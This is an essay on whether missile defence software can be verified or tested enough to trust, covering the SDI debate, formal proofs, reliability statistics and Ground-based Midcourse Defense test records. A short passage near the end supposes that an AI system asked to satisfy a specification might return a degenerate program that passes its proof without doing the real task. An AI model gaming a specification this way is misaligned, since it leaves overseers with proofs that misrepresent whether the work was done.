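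McCarthy was right that no such law exists. In a second draft, the August 1985 *Statement on SDI*, he quoted another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code in any foreseeable future. McCarthy replied that no principle rules out 10 million correct lines, or 100 million. His reply answers anyone who believed in a fixed limit, but not Parnas's narrower conclusion, which doesn't depend on such a limit.

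Slayton's *Speaking as scientists* helps explain why the two camps talked past each other. According to its abstract, physicists described SDI in terms of simple systems that obey fundamental laws, whereas computer professionals described complex systems and the way people produce them. A physicist can say that a laser beam of a given width must spread by a given amount. The critics of SDI's software could point only to how large projects had gone in the past. That record is weaker evidence than a law, because a better project might break the pattern, but it is still evidence, and anyone who expects a project to break the pattern should be able to say why.

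McCarthy's best evidence of this kind was the software that AT&T introduced when the US telephone network changed to electronic switching. He wrote in July that it was about as long as the proposed SDI program and structurally more complex, and that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The July draft implies a length of about 10 million instructions, while the August draft gives close to 50 million lines, which suggests that he was working from memory or informal reports.

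The Office of Technology Assessment drew the opposite lesson from telephones, writing that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. Both accounts can be true, since a system may work on its first day and still need years of correction before people can depend on it. A telephone company can make those corrections while the network is in use, because customers place calls every day, engineers learn from each failure, and a lost call rarely does much harm. A missile defence would get almost none of this experience before it was needed.

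In December McCarthy took a different approach in a further *Statement on SDI* (1985), arguing that hardware had caused far more failures than software in the space programme, and that SDI's managers would therefore have money and time to spare if software turned out to be the harder part. He proposed a survey of past projects to measure what share of failures, delays and overspending had come from software. It was a good proposal, and he admitted that in the meantime he was relying on impressions from newspapers.

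Even a survey that confirmed his impressions would only count failures, not show how many machines each one disables. A hardware fault usually disables one interceptor, but an error in a program that all of them run can disable them all at once, which is called a common-mode failure. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that if faulty software is replaced with a copy of itself, the copy will fail in the same way under the same conditions.

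### Can tests of the parts vouch for the whole?

The panel that Parnas had left wrote the Eastport Study Group report in December 1985. Its members partly agreed with him. They wrote that software technology was developing against "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and they called battle management, with its command and communications, the paramount problem of strategic defence. But they judged that the necessary software could be built with technology that could be developed within several years, provided that SDI's planners chose a system that made the programming easier.

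An earlier Pentagon study, the Fletcher Report, had implied a system whose parts coordinated closely. The Eastport panel preferred parts that depended less on one another, expecting such a system to be simpler and to survive damage better. Engineers could also test small parts of it and infer how the full system would perform. The panel also rejected the practice of designing the weapons and sensors first and writing software to control them afterwards.

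A missile defence is easier to test if its parts work independently. In an extreme case, 100 identical groups of interceptors never exchange data, and each defends against whatever comes within its reach. A test of one group then provides evidence about all of them. If every group can affect every other, there are 4,950 pairs whose interactions might go wrong, and many more combinations of three or four.

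This simpler design needs more interceptors. Suppose ten interceptors each choose one of ten missiles at random, without communicating. On average they will cover only about 6.5 missiles, because some will choose the same one. It would take 29 interceptors to cover 9.5 on average, even if none missed. The panel's own design would waste fewer shots than this because it kept some coordination. Software that people can test may well be worth the extra spending on interceptors.

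Parnas completed his essays about six months before the panel reported, so they don't directly address its design, but some of his points still apply to it. He had warned that most of the sensors and weapons would each need a large and complex program, so even a small part of SDI would be hard to verify. A test of a single group also cannot include decoys that the enemy has not yet revealed, or the effects of nuclear explosions in space. Anything unrealistic about the test also weakens conclusions drawn from it about the whole system.

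The inference also depends on the groups failing independently, the same assumption that makes simple kill-probability formulas too optimistic. A decoy that fools the software on one satellite will fool the same software on all the others. Loose coordination protects against errors that spread between groups, but not against an error that every group already contains. Planners could have different teams write the software for each group, but they would then have more programs to test, and the teams might still share a mistaken belief about Soviet warheads.

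Later experience gives some support to this worry about judging a whole system by its parts. The Federation of American Scientists describes the first US test that tried to combine systems such as Aegis and THAAD, an Army system that intercepts missiles late in their flight. The systems hit their targets, but there were failures in how their computers and communications worked together. Golden Dome's first stage relies heavily on such connections because it mostly links existing equipment.

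The Eastport panel also wanted the system to evolve continuously while in service, over a longer period than anyone had planned for other defence systems. Change is useful against an enemy who also changes, but each important modification weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so some of the confidence they gave has to be re-established. The Office of Technology Assessment cited research suggesting that large programs eventually reach a point where each round of changes introduces more errors than it removes. The Navy had carried out at least five major rewrites of one tactical system since the early 1960s.

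### Weapons that nobody has fully tested

SDI officials thought critics were holding their programme to an unusual standard. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either as a complete system. The office's analysts supported this argument by noting that both superpowers based deterrence on offensive nuclear forces that had never been operationally tested. It was reasonable to ask why the United States, which already relied on untested missiles for its survival, could not also use an untested defence.

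Minuteman is a less helpful precedent for missile defence than it appears, because its task is much easier to rehearse. A missile flies to a fixed point whose position its crew already knows. Engineers can launch one at a time over the ocean, and each flight resembles a wartime flight in most respects. Deterrence also survives a high rate of failure, because the enemy knows that even half of a large missile force could destroy its cities. A defence meant to protect cities would lose many of them if half of it failed.

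Aegis is a closer comparison, since it tracks and attacks moving objects under severe time pressure. Its combat software has about 2 million instructions. But a ship's crew can operate the system for years against aircraft and practice targets, and its programmers can fix faults between encounters. Parnas thought this process of use and correction was essential.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Aegis, Safeguard, air traffic control and the telephone network were all too different from a full-scale missile defence to be adequate models for SDI. The United States had developed missile defence software only for the terminal phase. Adding a boost-phase defence would introduce technologies that nobody had tried in battle, and adding a midcourse defence would probably make the software more complex than any in existence. The officials' precedents show that governments accept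 incomplete tests, sometimes sensibly, but they give much less reason to expect that SDI would work.

Some experts thought the software could be written. Frederick Brooks, a software engineer known for his book on why large programming projects run late, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing software engineering could not produce the kind of system SDI required. His testimony carries weight because he understood how difficult programming is. He had written that software systems have vastly more states than the computers they run on, and that no foreseeable invention would improve software as quickly as electronics had improved hardware. He and Parnas shared similar beliefs about software but disagreed about what a competent team could do. As the Office of Technology Assessment quotes it, Brooks's statement addresses whether people could build the software, but not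 how they would know they had built it correctly.

### How likely is a collapse in the first battle?

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether SDI was technically feasible, whether it could survive an attack, and whether anyone could meet its software requirements. The study's advisory panel included Parnas, Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel, and O'Dean Judd, who became chief scientist of the SDI organisation. In January 1987 the office held a workshop with people who had developed Safeguard, telephone switching systems and other large programs. They all agreed that nobody should start writing the software without a clear statement of what the system had to do, and no such statement existed.

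The analysts defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what the designers expected. A defence built to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. They called the figure arbitrary, and it sets a high bar for calling a failure catastrophic, since a defence that stopped 5,000 warheads and let the other 5,000 through would not qualify.

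On this definition, they found a "significant" probability, meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, which would presumably be the only time. They also thought the software might not pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and they saw little sign that software engineering was improving fast enough to change these conclusions. SDI officials disagreed, maintaining that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible.

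The finding is an expert judgement based on experience with other large programs. The analysts attached no number to it, so the study provides no figure for use in a model of the battle. This is consistent with their view that some questions might never be resolved about how dependable the software was and how far to believe any estimate of its dependability. The officials had no number either, and no comparable system whose record could support their confidence.

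### What a lower goal changes

Part of the dispute was about SDI's purpose. President Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas judged the software against that aim. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the SDI organisation had never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield and held that Reagan had not either. Its proposed first phase was meant to make Soviet planners less sure of an attack's outcome. The Eastport panel also did not expect early deployments to provide a nearly perfect defence.

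McCarthy's remark that deterrence does not require perfection is a strong reply to anyone who demands error-free software, because a partial defence can tolerate an error that makes it miss one warhead in fifty. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, still described the demand for unattainable perfection as one of the principal arguments against missile defence, but in that form the argument works only against proposals for a perfect shield.

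A missile defence could still collapse suddenly if its goal were lower. One shared error could cause a system meant to stop half of an attack to stop only a twentieth of it. Unknown decoys, unrealistic tests and the lack of time for repairs can cause such an error whatever the goal. The officials therefore could not answer these parts of Parnas's argument, which concern software, by setting a lower goal.

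A lower goal changes how much confidence a government needs. Suppose both sides put the chance of a collapse at 20 percent. The 80 percent chance that the defence would work might be enough to discourage a Soviet planner from attacking, but an American president who had given up other protections because of the defence would face a 20 percent chance of having none. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that the risk of software failure might seem tolerable in a first-phase system, because it would have little effect on the strategic balance.

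The risk is therefore tolerable only while leaders continue to accept that the defence may not work. Parnas offered the Office of Technology Assessment a definition of catastrophic failure in which the United States bases its defence on the assumption that the system will work, and somebody then discovers a major flaw. The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers overconfidence a greater risk than the defences themselves. A long run of successful tests can encourage that overconfidence, even if none resembled the attack that the defence would have to stop.

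## What does a mathematical proof that software is correct establish?

Nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack, so tests of battle software leave most of its possible inputs untried. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, which is why McCarthy wanted proofs for SDI's programs. Parnas thought such proofs would contribute almost nothing.

### A proof about four lines

Suppose a defence has x interceptors and its operators want to fire y of them at each warhead. This program works out how many warheads they can engage, q, and how many interceptors are left over, r:

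1. Set q to 0 and r to x.
2. If r is smaller than y, stop.
3. Subtract y from r and add 1 to q.
4. Go back to line 2.

With 44 interceptors and four per warhead, it stops at q = 11 and r = 0. With five per warhead, it stops at q = 8 and r = 4. The specification is that for any whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, the program stops with

x = q × y + r, and 0 ≤ r < y.

To prove this, we need a statement that is true every time the computer reaches line 2. Here x = q × y + r, with r ≥ 0, will do. It is true the first time, when q is 0 and r is x. Line 3 keeps it true, because

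(q + 1) × y + (r − y) = q × y + r,

and r can't become negative, since the computer reaches line 3 only when r is at least y. When the program stops, r is smaller than y, which completes the specification. The program must stop, because r falls by at least 1 each time round and never falls below 0.

This short argument covers infinitely many inputs. Proofs that a program is correct are nearly as old as electronic computers. McCarthy (1989) reports in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in the 1940s.

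The proof also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. If y is 0, perhaps because someone left a field blank, the program subtracts 0 forever. The proof is still valid because the specification excludes that case.

The proof also depends on how the computer does arithmetic, because a computer can store numbers only up to some maximum. Hoare (1969), who developed a logic for reasoning about programs, gave the example of a machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Depending on the machine's design, adding 1 to 3 might halt it, give 3 or give 0. The interceptor program avoids this problem because q and r never exceed x, but a program that adds up the interceptors at several bases might exceed the maximum.

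### From the program to the world

A proof of correctness verifies that a program meets its specification. Validation also involves checking whether the specification expresses what people want and whether the model behind it matches the world, and no proof about the program can settle either question.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) gives an example of a faulty specification. A program must split a number C into two factors, A and B, and the specification requires that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds a requirement that neither factor be 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 would still comply. The interceptor specification could have the same kind of fault. If its author forgot to require that r be smaller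 than y, a program that never assigned any interceptors would pass, because 44 = 0 × 4 + 44.

Experienced people make such mistakes too. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses programs that add characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Volunteers had submitted proofs for many versions, but one of these printed three dashes too few before a Hebrew letter with several marks attached. The specification did not account for how computers store such letters.

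Smith gives a false alarm as an example of a model that did not match the world. On 5 October 1960, the new US missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack after detecting the rising Moon. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radar echo from it arrives about two and a half seconds after the pulse. A computer programmed to treat all echoes as coming from nearby objects can match the Moon's echo to a later pulse and place the Moon within missile range.

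Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Smith argued that proving the radar's software correct would probably not have helped. The designers had not thought of the Moon, so they would have left it out of the specification, and a program that met the specification could still have given the false warning.

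For this reason Smith wanted computer scientists to stop calling such results proofs of correctness. He preferred "relative consistency", because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thought the work useful, because people who attempt a proof have to state their assumptions and often discover errors in the process.

Smith's argument also weakens McCarthy's proposal to test SDI's software in simulated battles. A simulation is also based on a model, so it can test whether a program handles the attacks its designers imagined, but not whether real attacks would resemble them. Smith argued that people also have to act on incomplete models. He was as uneasy about a person making a launch decision in a few seconds as about a computer doing it, and suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

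### What Turing's theorem rules out

Some critics of verification make the much stronger claim that proving software correct is mathematically impossible. David Crocker runs a company that sells verification tools. In *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, he reports that people have told him several times that the halting problem makes such proofs impossible.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by pron, recounts that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If such an algorithm, H, existed, we could write a program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would run forever if H returned yes and stop if H returned no. Given its own text, D would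 do the opposite of what H predicted. H would therefore be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether they meet a specification. The interceptor program shows why. If the computer runs any other program, M, before doing the division, the combined program meets the division specification only if M stops. A general method for checking that specification would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no method can do.

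These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but particular programs can still have proofs, as the four lines above do. A checking tool can also return "don't know", and programmers can then simplify the program until the tool succeeds, for example by giving every loop a maximum number of rounds. A participant in the online discussion *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* made the point that engineers don't need to verify software in general if they design their own systems to be verifiable.

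Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 also leaves open the possibility of proving a particular program correct. Roughly, it shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. So there may be correct programs that nobody can prove correct from a given set of axioms. The same argument could be made about any software, including a pocket calculator's, so to use it against missile defence in particular, a critic would have to show that every adequate battle management program is one of these unprovable cases.

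Parnas did not rely on either theorem. The practical obstacles are more serious, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find or read.

### Does anyone need to read the proof?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on verification, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, as they read it, restate it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere. Publication alone does little to establish that a proof is correct. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. In another case, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either.

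A proof about a program gets no such scrutiny. It is long and tedious, and has no interesting idea that a reader could use. De Millo and his co-authors concluded that people could only accept such proofs blindly or ignore them. Some supporters of verification wanted to reserve it for a few critical uses, including missile systems, but De Millo and his co-authors replied that high stakes would not make anyone read the proofs. They also believed that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for real work.

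In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) answered that computers can check the proofs. In a fully formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a fairly simple program can confirm this. People already trust compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, without reading their output. Computers have also checked a proof of the four-colour theorem, the theorem that Kempe's readers wrongly believed he had proved.

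Human readers also cannot always check a proof completely. When Thomas Hales proved a conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, reviewers worked on the proof for three years and reported that they believed it but could not fully check it. Hales then began a project to have computers check it.

This reply addresses the reading of proofs, but not the other objections De Millo and his co-authors raised. They observed that a proof is valuable only if the specification and the program come from independent sources. In real projects, people adjust each to fit the other, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both. They also warned that designers who believe a program has been proved correct may remove its safeguards. They quoted the designers of one programming language, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program written in it to be verified.

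Commenting on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering with the most naive version of verification. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) describes an event at which De Millo and Lipton still defended the paper.

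### Can a theorem be about a machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) sets out his argument. An algorithm is an abstract object, so people can prove things about it with certainty. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, so people can know how it will behave only from experience, and never with certainty. Fetzer concluded that trying to guarantee a program's performance by proof would gain little and could do harm.

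He was disputing Hoare's written claim that people could, in principle, deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Electrons can leak and chips can overheat, and no one can rule that out by reasoning from the text alone.

Defenders of verification mostly stopped claiming that it provides certainty, but they still defended the method. William Bevier and two colleagues, whose aim was accurate prediction, replied that a physical circuit behaves so much like its mathematical description that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejected such descriptions would have to reject physics as well. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal asked to put the dispute into perspective, thought that supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program works for an explanation of why it must work.

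Barwise thought mathematical models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who proposes to abandon testing altogether.

The defenders' argument is the stronger one for a computer in ordinary conditions, but missile defence is harder in two ways. Nuclear explosions may damage the electronics, so that the circuits no longer behave as described. The software also depends on a second model, of missiles, decoys and the sky, including things that an enemy built and concealed. The Thule computers could have executed every instruction as designed and still reported the Moon as an attack.

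### Parnas's objections after forty years

In his essay on verification, Parnas raised four main objections: real programs were too large, SDI had no specification to prove anything against, long proofs contain errors, and the available methods worked poorly for concurrent programs, which run many processes at once. On battle damage, he added that in 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and that the attempt relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

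The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and performed tidy mathematical tasks, whereas estimates for SDI began at about 10 million lines. Several projects have since proved the correctness of programs well over 500 lines long.

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that controls the computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers announced in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C code correct. A computer checked the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. It disproves the claim by De Millo and his co-authors that nobody could verify a program that does real work.

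In 2009 the developers' stated assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of low-level code. Paulson, drawing on information from Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, lists what the team still tests: code that the proof takes on trust, versions of the kernel that it doesn't cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test whether the kernel's interface is what they intended, which checks the specification.

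CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program prescribes. Its main developer, Xavier Leroy, estimated that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of definitions and proof. According to Paulson, researchers who tested C compilers found errors in CompCert, but in its unverified parts. He thinks the evidence suggests that verified code does not contain such errors.

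The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried these methods on military vehicles in the 2010s in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers began with control of an unverified part of its computer but could not use it to take over the rest. This was a realistic test against intelligent opponents. The proof helped because the engineers could state exactly what they wanted, which was that software in one compartment must not interfere with software in another.

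None of this comes close to 10 million lines. At seL4's rate, a program of that size would take about 23,000 person-years to verify, or 2,300 people working for a decade. Even that estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to length, which De Millo and his co-authors denied, because the parts of a large program interact. Each later change to the program would also require more proof.

AI may reduce the work that verification takes. By 2025 language models could write short programs together with proofs that a computer accepted. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) links the revived interest in verification to AI coding agents, because people don't fully understand the code these agents write and need some other assurance that it works. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, so it should reject an AI system's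 mistakes in reasoning. If AI reduced the work a hundredfold, the 23,000 person-years would become 230, and the size of the software would no longer be much of an objection.

Proof checkers have also largely answered Parnas's worry about errors in proofs, which he pictured as long arguments that only their author would read. Today the main risks are an error in the checker, which is small enough for many people to examine, and a theorem that doesn't mean what its readers think.

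Concurrent software remains difficult to verify, but methods have improved. The original seL4 proof covered a kernel that ran on a single processor core, which avoided most of the problem. In 2016 a team at Yale verified a small kernel, CertiKOS, for several processors that share memory. A battle management network would have many more computers, connected by links that fail unpredictably.

Engineers can now also prove that some systems will keep working if, for example, no more than one of their four computers fails. The proof does not apply if an attack destroys two, and nobody can guarantee that an attack will destroy only one. Such proofs therefore weaken Parnas's point about damaged equipment only for failures that engineers can describe and limit in advance.

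His objection about specifications has hardly weakened. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted by egdaylight on a blog about the history of computing, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, proving that a program meets its specification would not prevent most of them. AI could make this problem worse. A system told to find any program that meets a specification might return one that never assigns an interceptor, along with a valid proof. If the same system also wrote the specification, there would be no independent statement of what people wanted.

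McCarthy recognised part of the difficulty in *Computing for SDI*, where he wrote that people would need a program that simulates a battle and interacts with the defence software before they could prove anything about how the defence would perform. He thought proofs were especially important because the software would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. Such a proof could cover every attack that the simulation can generate, which might be far more than anyone could test, but it would not cover any other attacks.

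Proofs are therefore most useful for the parts of a missile defence that its designers control. Engineers could try to prove that the software never sends a firing order without the required authorisation, that a fault in the display can't change the tracking data, or that the program finishes its calculations on time for up to 10,000 objects. Each proof would rule out one way for the system to fail. To prove that the software recognises every warhead, engineers would first need a correct mathematical description of every warhead and decoy that an enemy might use.

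## How much testing would justify confidence?

Proofs do not show whether a defence will find and hit real warheads, so the evidence has to come from trials. Even a perfect trial record supports less confidence than most people expect, and that level of confidence is easy to calculate.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no bearing on the next. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would give the observed record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they would keep satisfies

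(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound by the 3/n rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

After ten trials without a failure, the system might still fail one time in four, since a system that unreliable would pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. Lowering the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, again without a failure. The bound is about 3 percent after 100 trials with no failures, and about 4.7 percent if there is one failure.

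The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that nobody changes the system between them, so strictly speaking, testers have to start counting trials from zero after every software update.

### Failures too rare to observe

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

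No practical test can establish a failure rate that low. At that rate, one machine would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first failure. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, observed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. With ten copies, each would still have to run for about 34,000 years.

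Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by measuring how quickly a program improves as they correct its errors and projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program. Its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent with one error removed to 0.08 percent with six removed. On that trend, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights once programmers had removed 23 errors, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Errors that often cause failures show up early in testing, and those that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause one. To reach a given average time between failures, testers of a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined at first had to run it for 22 times that long, and later for 70 times that long.

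Aircraft software runs constantly, whereas a missile defence has to work on the few occasions when someone attacks. Its reliability is therefore better measured by the chance of failure each time it has to act than by failures per hour. If we count a whole simulated battle as one trial, 3,000 battles without a failure put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on that chance. One computer could run 3,000 half-hour battles in about nine weeks.

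With simulated tests, the number of trials is no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they added that the doubt then concerns the software that generates the inputs and the software that judges the answers. The 0.1 percent would apply only to the simulated battles. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

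### What prior evidence adds

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have built similar systems before, or proved parts of the new one correct, and a Bayesian calculation combines such evidence with the test results. With no prior evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. In the simplest version of their formula, prior evidence counts as b extra hours without a failure, and the chance becomes

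(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

Suppose we want an even chance that the program will run for another million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. Then b, the prior evidence, has to be equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test supplies only 0.1 percent of the total evidence, so anyone who doubted the program beforehand has almost as much reason to doubt it afterwards.

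Prior evidence that strong is hard to find. If a team's methods have succeeded on all n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about those methods beforehand, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that chance is 86 percent. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Proofs could supply better prior evidence, because a proof gives reason to think that a program has no errors of a certain kind. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in their 2011 article that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

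For missile defence, the prior evidence also has to include evidence about the enemy. An analyst who starts out as confident as 200 trials without a failure would justify puts the chance of success on the next trial at 99.5 percent, and ten successful tests barely change that figure. The same ten tests move a colleague who starts with no view from 50 percent to 92 percent. The two can therefore disagree about whether to rely on the system even when they accept the same test results.

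### Twenty attempts in 24 years

In 2021 the Missile Defense Agency counted 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts by Ground-based Midcourse Defense since 1999. The Department of Defense (2018) had counted 10 in 18, so one more attempt added two successes. The likely explanation is a March 2019 test, pictured in Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*, in which the agency fired two interceptors at one target.

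The agency had another success in December 2023, when it tested an interceptor that can fire either two or three of its rocket stages, as Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* reported. That brings the record to 13 successes in 20 by the agency's method, or 12 in 20 if the pair fired in 2019 counts as one success. Critics subtract another because in a 2006 test the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. The head of the Pentagon's testing office scored this as "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*.

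| How the attempts are counted | Successes in 20 | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2019 interceptors count | 13 | 41% to 85% |
| The 2019 pair counts once | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| As above, without the glancing blow | 11 | 32% to 77% |

The width of the intervals matters much more than the dispute over scoring. On the middle count, four independent shots would have between an 83 and 99.9 percent chance of stopping a single warhead. With four shots at each, the chance of stopping ten out of ten warheads would be between 16 and 99 percent. These ranges don't account for a shared cause that defeats every shot.

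The intervals also assume that all 20 attempts tested the same design, when they tested several. The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* noted that 20 of the 44 interceptors then in service carried an older kill vehicle (the part that strikes the target) that had succeeded in two of four tests. That result is compatible with any success rate between 7 and 93 percent.

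CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development* interprets the record more favourably, attributing most of the failures to inconsistent manufacturing and problems with the tests themselves, and none to a basic flaw in the idea of destroying a warhead by hitting it. This is a good reason to expect improvement, because engineers can correct a manufacturing fault, but it is less reassuring about the interceptors already in silos, which came from the same production lines. An interceptor that fails to launch would let a warhead through just as surely as one based on a flawed idea. The test-by-test notes of Mostly Missile Defense (2013) include two interceptors that stayed in their silos, one because of a software error in a diagnostic check and the other because a support arm failed to retract.

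The tests were also easier than an attack would be. The agency chose the day of each test, and in 2005 it postponed one by a day for better weather. Up to 2013 it had launched an interceptor at night only once, and that kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. The system did not face an ICBM-class target until May 2017, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Homeland Missile Defense System Successfully Intercepts ICBM Target* (2017). The 2019 salvo sent two interceptors against one missile, but in a serious attack the missiles might outnumber the interceptors.

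The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still considers the system able to stop a small, simple attack. But *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its latest public assessment, published in March 2026, repeats a complaint the office has made since 2022. The Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability, and the tests have included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, debris and numbers of attacking missiles. The system did not fire at any target in the year the assessment covers. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an ICBM, and the system used the data to simulate an intercept.

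At this rate, testing alone could not justify confidence in the defence. To have a 95 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, a defence must have about a 99.5 percent chance of stopping each one. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take 600 realistic engagements without a miss. At four interceptors per engagement, the agency would use 2,400 interceptors, and at 20 engagements every 24 years, the programme would take 720 years.

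Long before then, the equipment would have changed. The next interceptor had still not reached its design review in August 2026, after problems with its rocket motor delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). When it enters service, the 20 earlier attempts will be only prior evidence of how well it works.

### Simulations in place of flights

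The Pentagon can't run hundreds of flight tests, so it supplements the ones it does run with simulations. Some simulations run entirely on computers, while others connect real equipment to simulated missiles. Before testers use a simulation to judge performance, an independent body is supposed to accredit it, which means deciding that it represents reality well enough for that purpose.

DOT&E reported in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024 that over 90 percent of the sensor and weapon models used in ground tests were accredited. The models of newer enemy missiles and of the debris left by a successful intercept were not. DOT&E judged the simulations as a whole inadequate for assessing how the system would perform in operation. It also found that enemies were developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency was modelling them.

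Debris can hide a warhead from later interceptors. To validate a model of debris, the agency has to hit realistic targets in flight and record what happens. It runs few flight tests partly because simulations are supposed to replace them, and this shortage of tests is part of the reason the simulations are weak.

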